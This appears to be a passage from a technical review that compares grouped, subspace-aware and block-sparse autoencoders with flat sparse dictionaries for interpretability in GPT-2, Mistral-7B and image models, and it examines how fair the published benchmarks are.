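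The method works worst on the kind of autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues found in practice. They expect spanning and shattering to produce clear groups, but dilution's mixed couplings make the groups less distinct, so they added the PCA check. Latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups further.

They therefore call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", but also the best tool available until better autoencoders exist. Goodfire does not consider it the most efficient approach either, and is developing architectures to find such features. An autoencoder that learned the groups during training would supply the missing list directly, and might also need fewer latents for each feature.

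## Do dictionaries built from subspaces do better than merging afterwards?

An autoencoder with built-in groups learns during training which directions belong together, so comparing it with a flat dictionary should show what is lost by merging latents afterwards. Grouped autoencoders have mostly done better so far, but those comparisons used only a few latents per concept from the flat dictionaries, never a complete merged set.

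### Sparsity for whole groups

Each group has several decoder directions, and its activations are coordinates in the subspace they span. The coordinates can be negative, so one direction covers both halves of an axis. The sparsity rule depends only on the length of the group's activation vector, √(f₁² + f₂² + …), which stays the same if the axes rotate within the subspace.

In a hand calculation, a group with two perpendicular directions encodes points on a circle of radius 1. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of λ = 0.1 times the length of the vector the group contributes. The best code moves every point from distance 1 to 0.9 and leaves its angle unchanged, which gives a loss of 0.095. A flat dictionary only approaches this loss as it adds more and more directions. A third direction would not lower the group's loss, because its penalty is already just λ times the length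 of the vector it contributes.

A TopK version keeps the k groups with the greatest lengths and sets the rest to zero. One group can then reconstruct the whole circle using only one of the k places. But this rule doesn't discourage splitting, since two groups that each handle half of the circle also reconstruct it perfectly.

### The subspace-aware autoencoder

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that raises the loss for such a split. A group's encoder and decoder together act as one matrix W, which maps the input to the group's contribution. The penalty is λ_dim times the sum of W's singular values, which measure how much W scales the input along each of its main directions. This penalty shrinks weak directions towards zero, so a group can use fewer dimensions than it has.

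When two groups share a circle, each needs its own matrix, so the autoencoder incurs the penalty twice. On a circle of radius 1 with λ_dim = 0.1, the lowest possible loss is 0.19 with one group and about 0.33 with two groups that each handle half the circle (again worked out by hand).

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single isolated feature, every solution with the lowest possible loss uses one group for almost every point, and that this group recovers the feature's subspace. The theorem has four conditions:

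- the feature's points are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius r in d dimensions;
- each group has at least d directions;
- only one group is active for each input;
- λ_dim is greater than 0 and less than r²/d.

The theorem does not show that training reaches this solution. It also leaves out other features. When several features are present, the encoder must select the right groups. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a guarantee for a slower selection method that picks groups one at a time. With ten active groups, the guarantee requires that no two subspaces contain directions with a cosine above 0.053. In a GPT-2 autoencoder with that many active groups, the closest directions in a typical pair of subspaces had a cosine of 0.131, so the guarantee does not apply, though the encoder may still select well.

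The penalty also disfavors rare features, because its size does not depend on how often a group is active. With λ_dim = 0.1, a circle of radius 1 gets a group only if the circle is present in more than one input in ten. A smaller λ_dim lowers this threshold proportionally.

In a test with artificial features of one to eight dimensions, the penalty only partly matched the number of dimensions each group used to the number in its feature. It reduced the number used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, and for eight-dimensional features from 8.1 to 7.9. The grouping itself worked well on the circle, sphere and helix that flat autoencoders had tiled, with a single group responding across each whole shape.

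### The comparison on GPT-2

The main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 24,576 decoder directions, with about 120 active per token, and was trained on 300 million tokens. The subspace-aware one divided its directions into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token. The flat designs were TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

| Measure | Subspace-aware | Flat |
|---|---|---|
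| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Family members predicted correctly | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% at best |
| Mean first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% at best |
| Automatic interpretation score | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. The grouped dictionaries lost 1.3 percentage points, three to four times as much as the flat ones. One likely reason is that a one-dimensional feature takes up a whole group and one of the 20 active places. In smaller dictionaries of 12,288 directions, the score fell from 99.0 to 98.4 per cent as the groups widened from two directions to eight.

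The family tests covered ten sets of words, such as weekdays, colours and countries. For the prediction test, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the group or latents that best detected a family, then trained a linear classifier on their activations to identify which member of the family was present. Absorption measures how much other latents represent a concept when its main latents don't fully represent it. For the interpretation score, a language model described a latent or group from examples, then predicted where else it would be active.

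Because the groups reconstruct less accurately at the same number of active directions, it is also worth comparing designs at similar reconstruction scores. The published results for 12,288 directions allow this:

| Design and active directions | Reconstruction | Members predicted | Family absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace-aware, 120 | 98.5% | 78.2% | 25.5% |
| Best flat, 30 | 98.7–98.8% | 52.7% | 26.5% |
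| Subspace-aware, 240 | 99.3% | 68.0% | 36.6% |
| Best flat, 60 | 99.2–99.3% | 66.1% | 43.4% |

At the lower level of reconstruction, groups are far better at predicting members but no better on absorption. At the higher level, they are only slightly better at predicting members, and the difference in absorption is smaller than the variation between training runs.

In Mistral-7B, the groups made the months easier to find. The rule that had selected 77 latents for month names in a flat dictionary selected eight groups, and two of them accounted for 67 per cent of the activity. But each group had eight directions, so the total was 64, not many fewer than the 77 in the flat dictionary.

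Dalili and Mahdavi also showed that Mistral-7B uses these subspaces. After prompts such as "The event happened in March. The event happened in", the model gave month names a probability of 86.1 per cent. Removing the month group's subspace lowered this to 40.9 per cent, while removing a random subspace had no effect. They did not test a merged set of flat latents in the same way.

### How fair are the tests to flat dictionaries?

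In the member test, each dictionary could use at most six decoder directions, either one group or up to six latents. To qualify, a latent also had to be active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to Monday is active on about a seventh of the weekday examples, so the rule excludes it, even though seven such latents would identify the day perfectly. The test therefore measures whether the latents that detect a family also encode the member. A dictionary might still encode the member in latents that did not qualify.

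Allowing 24 directions halved the gap, with the groups reaching 94.8 per cent and BatchTopK 86.7 per cent. In the smaller dictionaries, the gap at 120 active directions fell only from 12 points to 11. With 30 active latents, the larger allowance did not raise the flat scores, probably because no more than six latents per family had qualified.

The family absorption test also favours groups, because it treats each group as one unit but scores flat latents separately. If six flat latents share a concept, some of them can count as absorbing it from the others, but the test doesn't count absorption among a group's six coordinates. When Dalili and Mahdavi narrowed the groups from six directions to two, absorption rose from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, close to the best flat result. The wider groups may suit these concepts better, or they may just leave less of each concept outside the group.

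The first-letter test avoids this problem by scoring individual coordinates in every design. In the main comparison, the groups had about half the absorption of the best flat dictionary. But with 60 active directions instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than the groups (9.1 against 10.7 per cent). Also, a word's first letter is not a continuous feature.

Dalili and Mahdavi did not compare a group with the full set of flat latents that clustering or an Ising model might collect for the same concept. In their closest experiment, they used 256 artificial features and measured how much of the variance within each known subspace the autoencoder reconstructed. This measurement in effect merges every latent, with perfect knowledge of the subspace.

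With 64 active directions, the groups did 1.7 points worse than flat latents on one-dimensional features and up to 3.2 points better on larger ones. With 32 active directions, the groups explained 83.0 per cent of the variance in 16-dimensional features, compared with 47.1 per cent for flat latents. But they explained only 84.1 per cent of the variance in 12-dimensional features, compared with 94.3 per cent for flat latents. Each group in that run had eight directions, so a 12-dimensional feature needed two of the four groups that could be active at once.

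Merging would therefore lose little if a flat dictionary had enough active latents and we knew exactly which ones to merge. The main advantage of built-in groups would then be that we don't have to work out which latents belong together. When active latents are scarce, groups can also preserve large features that a flat dictionary fails to represent and that merging cannot restore.

### Block-sparse featurizers in image models

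In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested three grouped designs on image models. They call the designs block-sparse featurizers and the groups blocks. The vanilla design has separate encoder and decoder weights and keeps the k longest blocks. The Grassmannian design also keeps the k longest blocks, but it uses the same perpendicular directions for encoding and decoding. The group lasso design shortens every block and removes those below a threshold.

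In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first used artificial sums of known shapes. A single block of g directions explained 93 to 97 per cent of its shape's variance, close to the best possible 99 per cent. A TopK autoencoder, allowed to use its best g directions, explained about 53 per cent.

This is again a matched allowance rather than a full merge. If g equals the feature's dimension, flat latents along the half-axes would score only about 50 per cent, as with the capture score of Bhalla and colleagues. The 53 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of tiling, though the plotted reconstructions did break into scattered fragments.

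Allowing negative activations may explain part of the improvement. When Fel and colleagues removed the ReLU from SMixAE, another grouped autoencoder, and selected its groups by length, its score rose from 71 to 85 per cent.

For DINOv3, an image model from Meta, they compared designs by the number of bits needed to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits for specifying which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Grouping saves bits because one label identifies several directions. For example, specifying 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits, while specifying 48 of 24,576 separate latents takes 497.

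The Grassmannian design needed the fewest bits with two to four directions per block. The vanilla design did best with one to three, so in some settings single directions were at least as good as blocks. The flat dictionary used for comparison had the same design with one direction per block, so it had fewer directions in total. A flat dictionary with the same total would show more clearly how much grouping contributes.

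#### How many dimensions does a block use?

Fel and colleagues conclude that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions, because the average stable rank of a block stayed in that range even when blocks had 16 directions. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so weaker directions add little to it. By effective rank, another measure in the paper, blocks with 16 directions used about ten in the vanilla and Grassmannian designs.

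In InceptionV1, a block for curves was active at every orientation, whereas the neurons and flat latents that tile the range are each active over only part of it. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution combined loops that went round once (59 per cent of the variance), twice (18 per cent) and three times (12 per cent).

Each loop occupies a plane, so together they need six directions. If each loop's variance is split evenly between its two directions and the planes are perpendicular, the stable rank is only 3.4. The block had also smoothed the feature, since the first loop accounted for only 44 per cent of the variance in the network's own response.

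In DINOv3, another block followed the amount of sunlight on 12 different rendered objects. In the image generator SDXL, moving through a pretzel block changed how the generated pretzels were twisted. These examples show that position within a block can be meaningful, but Fel and colleagues did not test whether merged flat latents would work as well.

They also suspect that block sparsity would not suit language if applied directly, because they expect its features to have a different structure. The image results are therefore weak evidence about what groups would do in a language model.

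### Several concepts in one group

A built-in group can also combine separate features, which is the opposite error to tiling. A group of six directions can hold three circles in perpendicular planes and reconstruct any combination of them exactly. If the circles often occur together, putting them in one group also means fewer groups need to be active. Even if they never occur together, sharing a group leaves more groups free for other features.

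In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 autoencoder, one group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of its subspace. Another responded to sports, championships and awards. The length of such a group's activation vector shows that something from the set is present, but you need the vector's coordinates to tell which. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that combining related values this way may have lowered the interpretation scores, since a single description fits a mixed group less well.

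To show a calendar circle in the group for days and months, they fitted a projection that moved the 12 month averages towards evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates to fit 12 points, even a random arrangement would match about half of the variance, so the circle is weak evidence that the group had learned one. A better check would be to apply Engels and colleagues' test for irreducible features inside each group, which could show whether its contents separate into simpler features.
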